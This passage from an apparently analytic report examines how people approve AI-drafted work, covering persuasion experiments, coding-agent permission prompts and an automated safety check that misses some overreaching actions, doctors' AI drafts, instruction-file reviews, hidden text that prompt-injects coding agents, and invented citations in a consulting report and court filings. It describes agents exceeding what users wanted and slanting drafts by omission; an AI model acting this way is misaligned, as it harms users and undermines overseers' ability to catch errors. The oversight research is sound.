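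Both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone. The rationales increased agreement without improving decisions further, and there were signs that they led evaluators to reject more promising but unconventional ideas. However, a later article about the experiment, iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers as finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales.

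The evaluators were making accept-or-reject decisions on real submissions, which is close to what happens at an approval gate. An agent that attaches a fluent explanation to each draft may therefore get more drafts approved without helping the approver choose between them. Dishonest explanations can have this effect too. In an online experiment with 589 people, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that deceptive AI-written explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones.

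### Learning a slant over many decisions

Most approvers see many drafts from the same agent. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied repeated exposure in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using a simple task that let them measure bias exactly. People saw a set of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder and half were happier.

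The first 50 people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on these answers, and its output was "more sad" 65 per cent of the time, which exaggerated the slight bias. A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets each. After each answer, they saw the network's output and could change their own answer.

Participants changed 32.7 per cent of their answers when the network disagreed with them and 0.3 per cent when it agreed. People who saw nobody else's answer changed about 4 per cent. Agreement made people almost certain to keep an answer, whether or not it was right.

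As an illustration, if reviewers gave up their objections to drafts at the same rate, a reviewer who initially objected to 60 per cent of harmful drafts would still object to about 40 per cent after reading the agent's case for each. The real rate is probably lower for a contract clause than for a face seen for half a second, because the reviewer can reread the clause.

The people in this experiment also became more biased in the answers they gave before seeing the network's. They answered "more sad" 50.7 per cent of the time in the first block of trials with the network and 61.4 per cent in the last. Another group, who saw other people's answers instead, showed no such increase.

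It was reasonable to learn from the network, which judged 66 per cent of the sets correctly, compared with 63 per cent for the people who had produced its training data. But its errors mostly went in one direction, and people picked up that bias along with whatever was useful.

Glickman and Sharot measured this drift while people were still using the network, so it does not show how long the bias lasted. In another experiment, they tested people after showing them AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent of which showed White men. Participants picked a White man as the most likely financial manager in 32.4 per cent of trials before seeing the pictures and 38.2 per cent afterwards. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no significant change. The bias therefore continued after people had stopped looking at the pictures, but the experiment tested them only within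 the same session. Glickman and Sharot say that further research must establish whether it lasts longer.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports a similar effect for text. Short character descriptions written by GPT-3.5 strengthened or reversed people's gender stereotypes, depending on the descriptions' slant.

An accurate system improves people's judgement in the same way. When people estimated what share of moving dots went to the right, working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm whose estimates averaged about 25 points too high raised people's own estimates by about 2 points. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. A biased agent may therefore influence an approver who thinks she is resisting it.

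### How far AI text moves its readers

A recipient may see only one message from the agent. The largest experiments on persuasion by AI compare a single message with a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models had instructions to argue for a set position. People rated their agreement with that position out of 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

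Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and those with GPT-4.5 moved people by about 10.5 points. A 200-word message from the same model moved people by about 7 points, 3.6 fewer than a conversation. An approved email is more like the message than the conversation, so 7 points is the better guide to its effect. But an approver who discusses a draft with her agent is exposed to the more persuasive format.

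Factual claims persuaded people more than psychological techniques did. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Providing facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, so an agent would gain little from knowing a lot about the finance director.

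The most persuasive versions also made more false claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to focus on information, and 62 per cent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78 per cent were accurate.

False claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, though. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that making more false claims increased persuasion. When they told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An approver who removed every false statement from a message might therefore leave most of its persuasive effect.

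Checking that many claims is also slow. At three minutes each, the time Lijo assigned to a lookup in the reviewing experiment, 25 claims would take an hour and a quarter. A long list of facts makes a document more convincing and slower to check, and the reader may take the list as a sign that somebody has already checked the facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues also built a version of a system that oracle theorists worry about, one that selects text for its predicted effect on a reader. They trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind, generated at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. With openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, even though nobody instructed the system to mislead. With leading commercial models, it increased persuasion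 by only about 0.6 points on average.

Ordinary updates can have a larger effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. A company that had learned how far to trust the older version could have switched to the newer one without noticing a difference in the quality of the prose.

### Signatures and labels

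Experiments so far have found little evidence that a manager's signature makes an email more convincing, or that a label saying an AI system wrote it makes it less convincing.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

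Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The rise was about 1 point smaller with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be chance, and practically the same with the AI label as with no label. About nine in ten readers believed the labels, so inattention doesn't explain why they had so little effect. The labels also didn't significantly affect how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

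The experiment could not rule out a small effect of labeling. It had enough participants to detect differences of about 3 points, and the true gap between the AI and human labels could plausibly have been nearly that large. Older readers did respond about 3 points less to the AI label than to the human one. The 9.7-point change may overstate what a message would do elsewhere, because Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people have firm views, and particularly because they compared people before and after reading and had no group that read nothing.

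Sometimes a label has the opposite effect. In the experiment with the faces, Glickman and Sharot told some people that the network's answers came from a person, and told others that a person's answers came from an AI system. This is how often people changed their answer when the other answer disagreed with theirs:

| Who really gave the answers | People thought it was AI | People thought it was a person |
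|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Person | 31.8% | 11.3% |

The changes roughly doubled or tripled when people believed that the answers came from AI, and the answers' actual source mattered much less. People probably thought that a machine would be good at this task. Similarly, Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes a study by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to opposing views when told the views came from AI, because they considered AI better informed and less intent on persuading them.

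These results weaken, but do not refute, the idea that the finance director believed the email because the manager had signed it. The human author in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues was an unnamed expert, but the director knows the manager and relies on her to have read the contracts. A fair test would send colleagues the same report under a known manager's name, the agent's name, or both names, and record what they decide and whether they check anything. A signature might well have little effect on whether readers agree but a large effect on whether they check, and the label experiments did not measure checking.

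### Whether shifts this small matter

A shift of 7 points out of 100 leaves most people's decisions unchanged. Suppose readers' initial support for a proposal is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each reader acts if their support is above 50. A message that raises everyone's support by 7 points changes the decisions of the 7 readers in 100 who started just below 50, and they won't include anyone with a firm opinion or a decisive fact.

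Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people to some extent. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* found that a slant in AI search results strongly affected attitudes to ranked-choice voting, a little-known voting method, but had less effect on people who had come across the idea before. This suggests that an approver who buys cartons every year is less easily swayed than one who has just taken over the job.

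*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* found that messages by AI models were about as persuasive as messages by ordinary people. If the manager had written the email herself, it would probably have persuaded the finance director about as much. The agent's influence comes mainly from the direction of its slant, because managers who write their own emails lean in different directions, but everyone who uses the same model gets the same slant.

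Much of the effect also fades. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. This is more reassuring about elections that are months away than about contracts, because the director may sign a contract on the afternoon he reads the email, and it stays in force after he has forgotten the argument.

Most of the participants were paid volunteers with nothing to lose by changing their minds about fracking. People may be harder to persuade when a mistake would cost them money, though a financial stake does not always make them check more carefully. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants approved or refused real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI system's predictions of default. They were more likely to override the system when explanations revealed that it penalised women or non-White borrowers. When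 their own bonuses depended on repayment, they still wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations. They did this less when the explanations were purely financial, so they seem to have been avoiding an uncomfortable fact rather than the effort of reading. An employee whose bonus depends on finishing a deal may have a similar reason not to read the contract.

Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people outside a survey would choose to have a long political discussion with an AI system. This is less of an obstacle at work, where reading the comparison is part of the manager's job.

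A more serious limitation is that these experiments mostly use questions without a correct answer, like whether the death penalty should be legal. The results therefore apply best to the parts of a draft that call for judgement, such as which option to recommend, which risk to mention first and how strongly to word a warning. The experiments with planted errors are a better guide for facts that can be checked against a document, such as dates and what Alder will charge.

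The experiments also used models that are now old. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be only about 1.6 points more persuasive, but found that changes in training methods could add more. Current models might therefore be somewhat more persuasive, more accurate, or both.

### Forming a judgement before reading the draft

Human approval is supposed to add a second opinion to the agent's. If the approver forms her opinion by reading the agent's draft, the two opinions are not independent, and she will tend to miss a slant in the draft because it has influenced her own view.

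A second approver who reads the same draft is open to the same influence, but one who reads the two contracts before opening the comparison has a better chance of reaching a different answer.

The approver could also write down her own view before reading the AI's text. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. This habit is sensible, but it has not been shown to solve the problem. The people who judged faces always answered before seeing the network's answer, yet they changed their answers about a third of the time when it disagreed, and their judgments still shifted over time.

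If a company recorded its approvers' views on a sample of decisions before they saw the agent's draft, it could see how often the draft changed those views and in which direction. Changes that nearly all favoured the same supplier, or the same kind of risk, would be worth investigating even if each looked reasonable. The company could also occasionally have approvers decide a few cases without the agent and compare their answers with those they gave before they started using it.

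The order in which the agent presents its work might matter too. In the experiment by Lane and colleagues, written rationales raised agreement without improving decisions, so an approver could ask to see the figures and the source clauses before the argument. In the carton case, the approver would still have depended on the agent's choice of clauses. But if she had spent five minutes beforehand listing what could change the yearly bill, she might well have included a minimum purchase.

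## What records of approval in everyday use show

A company that uses a gated agent in ordinary work can count how often people accept, edit or reject the agent's proposals, but unlike an experimenter, it rarely knows how many of them were bad. This makes its records hard to interpret, and the records from two well-documented uses seem at first to contradict each other. Programmers approve nearly every command that a coding agent asks to run, while doctors ignore most of the replies that AI systems draft for them.

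### Commands and plans

Users of Claude Code accepted 93 per cent of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. In August, Anthropic gave the figure as 97 per cent. The fall in refusals from 7 in 100 to 3 in 100 could mean that users became less careful, that Claude proposed fewer bad commands, or that the users who refused most often gave up manual approval. The two percentages alone don't show which of these happened.

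A high approval rate doesn't by itself show careless review. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. One refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless ones that she would rather do another way. The other refuses 30 harmless requests and approves all 10 harmful ones. Both approve 97 per cent of requests, but the first catches every harmful request and the second catches none. The approval rate alone would reveal a problem only if harmful requests outnumbered refusals. If 5 per cent of requests were harmful, someone who refused 3 per cent of all requests could stop at most three in five of the harmful ones.

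Anthropic's automated check approves an even larger share of actions than people do. In March, Anthropic reported testing it on 10,000 actions from its employees' real work, and it blocked only 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. Yet it caught a far larger share of dangerous commands than people did in the experiment with 1,053 testers. The percentages come from different sets of actions, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a reviewer can approve almost everything and still be good at catching harm.

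Users reject plans much more often than single commands. When Claude sets out what it intends to do and asks for approval, they refuse 39 per cent of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more closely. That is plausible, because a user can compare a plan with what she wants, whereas a single command often makes sense only to someone who has followed the work so far.

However, some of the difference comes simply from how much each request covers. If a user refuses each command with a probability of 3 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that she refuses at least one of 16 commands is

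1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 0.39

Over a task with 16 requests, a user would be as likely to object to at least one command as to reject a plan. Rejecting a plan may also be a routine way to ask for a revision while little work would be lost. If a user rejects a plan because she prefers another approach, the plan was not necessarily harmful.

The contrast still suggests that an agent should ask for approval at a level where the approver has an opinion. The purchasing manager would have had little to say about a request to open a file. But if the agent had first proposed to compare the suppliers on price, delivery and payment terms, she might have added minimum orders to the list. Approving a plan doesn't settle the details, though. If the agent had proposed to read both contracts in full, she would have approved that too, and the agent could still have left the clause out of the comparison.

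### Users who switch the prompts off

The approval rate covers only the prompts that users see, and many users have chosen to see fewer. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules allow any command. Many more allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything a command can.

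62 per cent of users had also at some time either bypassed the prompts or told Claude to stop asking about commands. That figure includes people who did so only once, but a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Nobody approves or rejects individual commands in those sessions, so even dangerous commands don't affect the approval rate.

Frequent prompts seem to be part of the reason. Gusto, a company Anthropic describes, adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were starting to bypass the checks entirely. A company that requires approval for every small step may therefore get less human review than one that requires it for fewer.

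### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how often things went wrong with manual approval and with the automated check. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data for this purpose. A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how much harm the agent's actions did. Deleting rows from a live database would score 7, and leaking a company's entire source code would score 10. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

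Among flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval involved harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These figures don't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. People who work on live systems, where a mistake does more damage, may be more cautious and prefer manual approval. Early users of auto mode may also have been more experienced or given Claude clearer instructions.

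The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions of each type, 63 of each type involve serious harm, and the safety systems flag all of those. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones in total, the share with serious harm is 6.3 per cent for manual sessions and 2.4 per cent for automatic ones, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions of each type its systems flagged.

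Manual approval also doesn't guarantee that a person saw the harmful command, because a user's own rule may have let it through. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, so the comparison may partly measure the damage done by loose rules rather than by careless reading.

The result agrees with the experiment on testers, in which people and the check judged the same commands. So the check probably stops some serious actions that users would have approved, but the flagged sessions don't give a reliable estimate of how many.

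The check also has gaps. Before releasing it, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed about nine of them, or 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to clean up a proposed code change without meaning it to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic warned that someone who carefully approves every action by hand might be worse off with the check.

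The check is designed to judge actions and would be hard to adapt to reports and emails. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations before the check runs, so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. This makes sense for a command, which does the same thing whatever Claude writes about it, but a reviewer of a report has to judge the words themselves. In the March design, the check also didn't examine edits to files inside the user's project, because programmers can review those later. It would therefore not have examined the eight lines that made Alder the default supplier.

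### Replies to patients

Many patients can write to their doctors through an online portal, and some hospitals show the doctor a reply drafted by an AI model. The doctor can start from the draft or from a blank page, and only she can send the reply.

Doctors who are offered AI-drafted responses mostly write their own instead. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 American studies, seven of them in working clinics. Average use of the drafts in these pilots was no higher than 20 per cent. In one, clinicians used only 2.6 per cent of drafts with little or no editing.

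An early pilot at Stanford ran for five weeks in the summer of 2023. On average, its 162 clinicians started from the AI's draft in 20 per cent of the replies where they had one. In primary care, the figure ranged from 11 per cent for nurses to 44 per cent for pharmacists. The drafts didn't save time, but among the 73 clinicians who completed surveys before and after the pilot, the average rating of mental load fell from 61 to 47 out of 100.

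Later use looked similar. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that staff started from the AI draft 19.4 per cent of the time in a study of more than 55,000 messages between October 2023 and August 2024. Staff preferred short, readable and informative drafts, and doctors liked a more neutral tone than support staff did. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI drafts and also found low use in real clinics, where clinicians nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it.

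A Dutch hospital is a partial exception. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) covers 919 replies sent by 100 physicians in 2024. The physicians started from the AI draft for 58 per cent of replies. By one measure of matching words, only 43 per cent of those replies, or a quarter of the total, kept more than a tenth of the draft. By a second measure, the replies below this cut-off still shared 58 per cent of their words with the draft, compared with 16 per cent for replies started from a blank page. The physicians may therefore have kept more of the drafts than the first measure suggests.

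The doctors had the same opportunity as Claude Code's users to approve without checking, but they mostly didn't. These records are evidence against the idea that people automatically approve whatever an AI system writes.

The economic models suggest that the difference arises partly because a doctor who rejects a draft has a good alternative. She can write three or four sentences herself in a couple of minutes, whereas a programmer who refuses a command may halt the whole task. The doctor also knows medicine and often knows the patient, and the reply goes out under her name to someone she may see next week. Some of these conditions held for the finance director's email from the purchasing manager, but few would hold for a forty-page analysis that nobody else in the office could write.

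Starting from a draft is also different from approving it. The nearest equivalent to the programmers' 97 per cent would be the share of drafts that doctors send unchanged, and the pilot with the 2.6 per cent figure suggests that this share is tiny. Comparing approval rates across different kinds of approval step means little unless the people at each step are making the same choice.

### Whether reviewing a draft saves time

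At NYU, staff took a median of 331 seconds to respond when they started from a draft and 355 seconds when they wrote from scratch. They used only a fifth of the drafts, so the 24-second saving averages less than five seconds per draft, about as long as it would take to glance at a draft and reject it. NYU Tandon reports that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often cancelled out the saving.

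In the Dutch data, physicians who kept a substantial part of the draft took 19 seconds longer to begin their reply than those who wrote from scratch, then spent 14 seconds less writing it. Total times barely differed. Replies that started from a draft were also about 60 per cent longer, so patients received more text for the same effort, though not necessarily more information.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* compared 52 physicians at UC San Diego who received drafts with 70 who did not. Those who received drafts spent longer reading messages, took about as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. According to Hu and colleagues, physicians in examples from that study kept the drafts' pleasantries but made substantive changes to the rest.

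If reviewing text takes as long as writing it, a hospital under pressure to save time can do so only by reviewing less. The pilots showed no sign that doctors had done this, but most of the pilots were short and the participants knew the tool was being evaluated.

### What doctors change, and why

Some drafts needed changing because they were wrong. Hu and colleagues report that some drafts contained invented content or reflected a poor understanding of the patient's circumstances, and that drafts were worse for complicated questions. In a simulated study of cancer patients' messages, about 7 per cent of drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. That study and all seven pilots in working clinics used an older model, GPT-4.

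Other drafts left out questions a doctor would ask. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) trained models on nearly all of 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary-care clinicians, then compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies to 700 other messages. Without special guidance, three small, openly available models asked about symptoms in 2 per cent of drafts, while clinicians did so in 36 per cent of replies. The models gave a medical assessment in 89 per cent of drafts, and clinicians in 34 per cent of replies. Rewarding the models during training for covering the same themes as clinicians raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to 29 per cent.

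Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux and wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might call for some changes to her diet. The physician replied by asking whether she could be pregnant.

The draft may have contained no false statement, so this is an omission much like the missing contract clause. But the example doesn't show a physician catching an omission, because the clinicians in the data wrote their replies without seeing a draft. Although Dartmouth's article reads as if the hospital's portal already offered AI drafts, Seegmiller and colleagues explain that they could not use their models on live messages. A physician who had first read a draft about changes to diet might still have thought of pregnancy, or might have spent her attention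 on improving the dietary advice.

The study also shows that a draft can need heavy editing without being bad. When the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was given guidance on what clinicians usually cover, about 20 per cent of the content in its drafts matched the clinician's reply, and the drafts covered 43 per cent of what the clinician had written. From these figures, Seegmiller and colleagues estimate a 26 per cent saving in edits. When they used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the estimated saving was 24 per cent.

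A doctor who wanted to send exactly what she would have written herself would have to change a competent colleague's reply almost as much as an AI draft. Many of her changes would reflect taste or habit, so a hospital that counted every edit as a corrected error would greatly overestimate how many errors its doctors catch.

Newer models may need fewer edits. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) asked clinicians to rate replies to 51 messages. The clinicians thought replies from two AI systems run by the hospital would need less editing than drafts from the commercial records system, mostly because the hospital systems' replies were more complete and more empathetic. The systems differed less in correctness. Drafts may therefore become pleasant enough to send before they become much more reliable, and doctors might then check them less.

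### Human and AI reviews of instruction files

Some approved text goes to other AI agents. Many software projects keep an instruction file, written in ordinary prose, that lists the commands coding agents should run, the conventions they should follow and the files they should leave alone. A mistake in it can affect all the work agents later do on the project. Programmers can test code by running it, but they have no simple test for whether a written rule is necessary or out of date.

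Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 proposed changes to such files in popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. About a third of the changes carried explicit signs that an AI system had written them or helped to. The reviews went as follows:

| What reviewers did | Changes |
|---|---|
| Left no real review of any part | 721 |
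| Commented on other parts of the change but not the instruction file | 949 |
| Commented on the instruction file without raising a concern | 408 |
| Raised at least one concern about the instruction file | 792 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that about 72 per cent of the changes received no substantive review. This conclusion is slightly too harsh, because a reviewer may read a good file carefully and find nothing to criticise. But that explanation is less convincing for the 949 changes where all the comments were about something else. A simple count would treat these as reviewed, although there is no evidence that anybody read the instructions.

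When people did comment on the files, about 25 per cent of their comments concerned a missing rule, command or example, compared with 5 per cent of AI reviewers' comments. Spelling, layout and similar matters made up a larger share of AI reviewers' comments (19 per cent) than of people's (3 per cent). This is some of the best evidence that human approvers can catch omissions in ordinary work, at least when they know the project well.

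In 139 cases, people and AI systems both reviewed a change with an AI-written instruction file. In 109 of these, or 78 per cent, the AI review missed at least one substantive concern that a person raised. This figure doesn't count the problems that AI reviewers raised and people missed. Reviewers may also not repeat a problem that somebody has already pointed out.

Yang and colleagues therefore gave three AI review tools the full projects and checked whether the tools found 1,912 concerns that people had raised. The best tool found 3.9 per cent of them, and all three together found 6.9 per cent. Authors had often acted on the concerns that the tools missed, so those concerns weren't mostly trivial.

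Such low figures should be read with some caution. The tools got no credit for valid concerns that no person had raised, and about a third of one tool's reviews were so short that they barely addressed the file. The tools also ran on models that AI companies have since replaced. Above all, two people might not raise the same concerns either. The clinicians' replies to patients differed about as much from one another as from the AI drafts, and software maintainers' reviews may vary in the same way.

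### Why automated checks do better on commands

An automated check was much better than people at stopping dangerous commands, but AI reviewers did badly on instruction files. The two tasks require different knowledge. Deleting a live database is dangerous in almost any project, so a check can learn to recognise it from examples elsewhere, and it isn't affected by boredom after fifty prompts. Whether a project still needs a particular rule depends on its history and on what its maintainers want, much of which nobody has written down.

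The check's mistakes fit this explanation. It usually recognised dangerous actions but misjudged whether the user had agreed to them. AI tools are also much better at reviewing ordinary code than at reviewing instruction files. Yang and colleagues cite tests in which individual tools found 20 to 32 per cent of the problems in code, and another in which the strongest scored above 70 per cent.

But the testers also had nothing to lose, while the maintainers were looking after their own projects. If the maintainers had faced hundreds of permission prompts, they might have done as badly as the testers. The evidence supports using automated checks for dangers that look alike everywhere and leaving questions about what the organisation wants to people, but it doesn't establish how well people would answer those questions under pressure.

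A person and an AI system that review the same change don't always read the same text, though an organisation that uses both may also assume they do. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found cases on GitHub where AI agents received text that people did not see on the page. These cases were rare, at about 16 per million items, and most were harmless notes that projects had left for their own agents. Attacks made up about one in 3.3 million items.

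### Errors that nobody noticed

A log of approvals can't show harmful content that everyone overlooked. In the carton example, the log would show three approvals and one edit. Someone who measured the manager's care by her edits would give her some credit for changing the greeting.

The larger sets of records also miss problems that nobody noticed. Anthropic's 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The flagged-session comparison includes only harm that the safety systems detected, and Yang and colleagues could count only the concerns that a reviewer had raised. In a hospital's records, a wrong dose that a doctor failed to correct looks the same as a right one. Omissions leave even less trace, because there is no text for the doctor to change.

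To find out what approvers miss, an organisation has to check a random sample of the approved text against the original sources. If two auditors do this separately, they can also estimate how many errors neither has found. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 errors appear on both lists. The first auditor found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 60 per cent, so there are probably about 12/0.6 = 20 errors in all. Together they found 16, which leaves about four. This works only if the auditors' misses are unrelated. If both tend to overlook missing clauses, their estimate will be too low, and the error will be larger when the omissions are harder to spot.

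## Cases of damaging approved text and who answered for them

Everyday records rarely show what approvers missed, but it often comes out after a public failure, when people investigate who read the text, what was wrong with it and who noticed. The best-documented failures so far mostly involve invented references. Several came from chat tools rather than agents, but in each case somebody released the text under their own name or their organization's.

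### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that penalises jobseekers for missing their obligations. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025, and DEWR published it on its website. The report cost about A$440,000, or US$290,000.

Both organisations had a chance to catch the report's errors. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems, nine about broken links in footnotes and three about page numbers, according to emails DEWR later released. So somebody had checked the links as far as footnote 138, but the footnotes to the invented books had no links to check.

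Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, alerted the media to the errors, according to Fortune (2025). DEWR received a journalist's questions on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report. Deloitte had cited two books that did not exist, as their supposed author confirmed, and an article by another scholar that did not seem to exist either. Five days later the journalist asked about a court case. Deloitte had quoted two sentences from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judge's orders, but the orders had no such paragraphs.

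Deloitte first told the press that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". It also sent DEWR a list of corrections that replaced one of the invented books with the same real book chapter in six footnotes, without page numbers. This was a fair correction if Deloitte's staff had used that chapter all along and the AI tool had garbled its title. If they found the chapter only afterwards, it could not have been their source, though it might still support what they had written.

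DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. In September, DEWR learned from a letter Deloitte had sent to another department that Deloitte's staff had also used AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations. According to the correspondence, DEWR then demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22 per cent of the price. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. In a letter of apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted responsibility for failing to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes".

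Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. Rudge disagreed, telling PQ Magazine in *AI errors ‘star’ in Deloitte report* that nobody could trust recommendations built on such a method. The invented footnotes show that nobody had checked them properly, but not whether the analysis of the welfare system was wrong. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed the review that cleared the findings, so it was not an outside review.

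### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers and people who represent themselves have also filed documents that cite court cases an AI system made up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material. It also includes some decisions where AI use was only alleged.

The database held 129 cases from 12 countries around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. Charlotin had counted 1,352 by April 2026. Vaquill (2026) reported a total of 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Some of this growth may come from judges and opponents looking harder. The count also can't be used to work out how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted.

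In *Johnson v. Dunn*, which a federal court in Alabama decided in July 2025, a lawyer asked ChatGPT for cases to support two motions and added them without looking them up. Neither the colleague who had drafted the motions nor the head of their practice group, whose name was also on the documents, checked the additions. The opposing lawyers discovered that the cases were invented the same month the motions were filed. The judge publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines had evidently not deterred others. She did not punish their firm, which had warned its lawyers about using AI for research.

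Other courts have been milder. In February 2026, a federal appeals court in *Fletcher v. Experian* ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over an AI-drafted brief that contained invented quotations.

Looking up a case takes a few minutes, and the opposing lawyers have a strong reason to do it. Few other documents get a reader so motivated to find errors. In the carton example, Birch would have been glad to find that the comparison left out the clause, but nobody would have shown Birch the comparison.

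Lawyers who use specialist research tools still need to check the output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found hallucinated answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time in legal research systems that retrieve real documents.

### Withdrawn mathematics papers and proof checking

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation.

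OpenAI had warned readers that some results without a computer-checkable proof "could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Each manuscript listed only "OpenAI" as its author, so no individual vouched for any of them. In the Proofs and Prompts essay *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls this highly unusual in mathematics.

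A reader can easily miss a sign error, which may be a single character in a long, otherwise sound argument. A proof checker would normally catch it. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, but none of the three withdrawn ones did.

A Lean user writes a theorem as a formal statement and then writes a proof of it. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and what has already been proved. It checks even the steps that look obvious, and it is as thorough at the end of a long proof as at the start. If a sign is wrong, a later step will usually fail to follow, and Lean will reject the proof.

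When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, provided Lean's kernel has no bug (it has had at least one) and the proof contains no shortcuts. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, describes two shortcuts. An author can assume something as an extra axiom instead of proving it, or leave a gap marked "sorry". A Lean user can find both by having Lean list all of the proof's assumptions.

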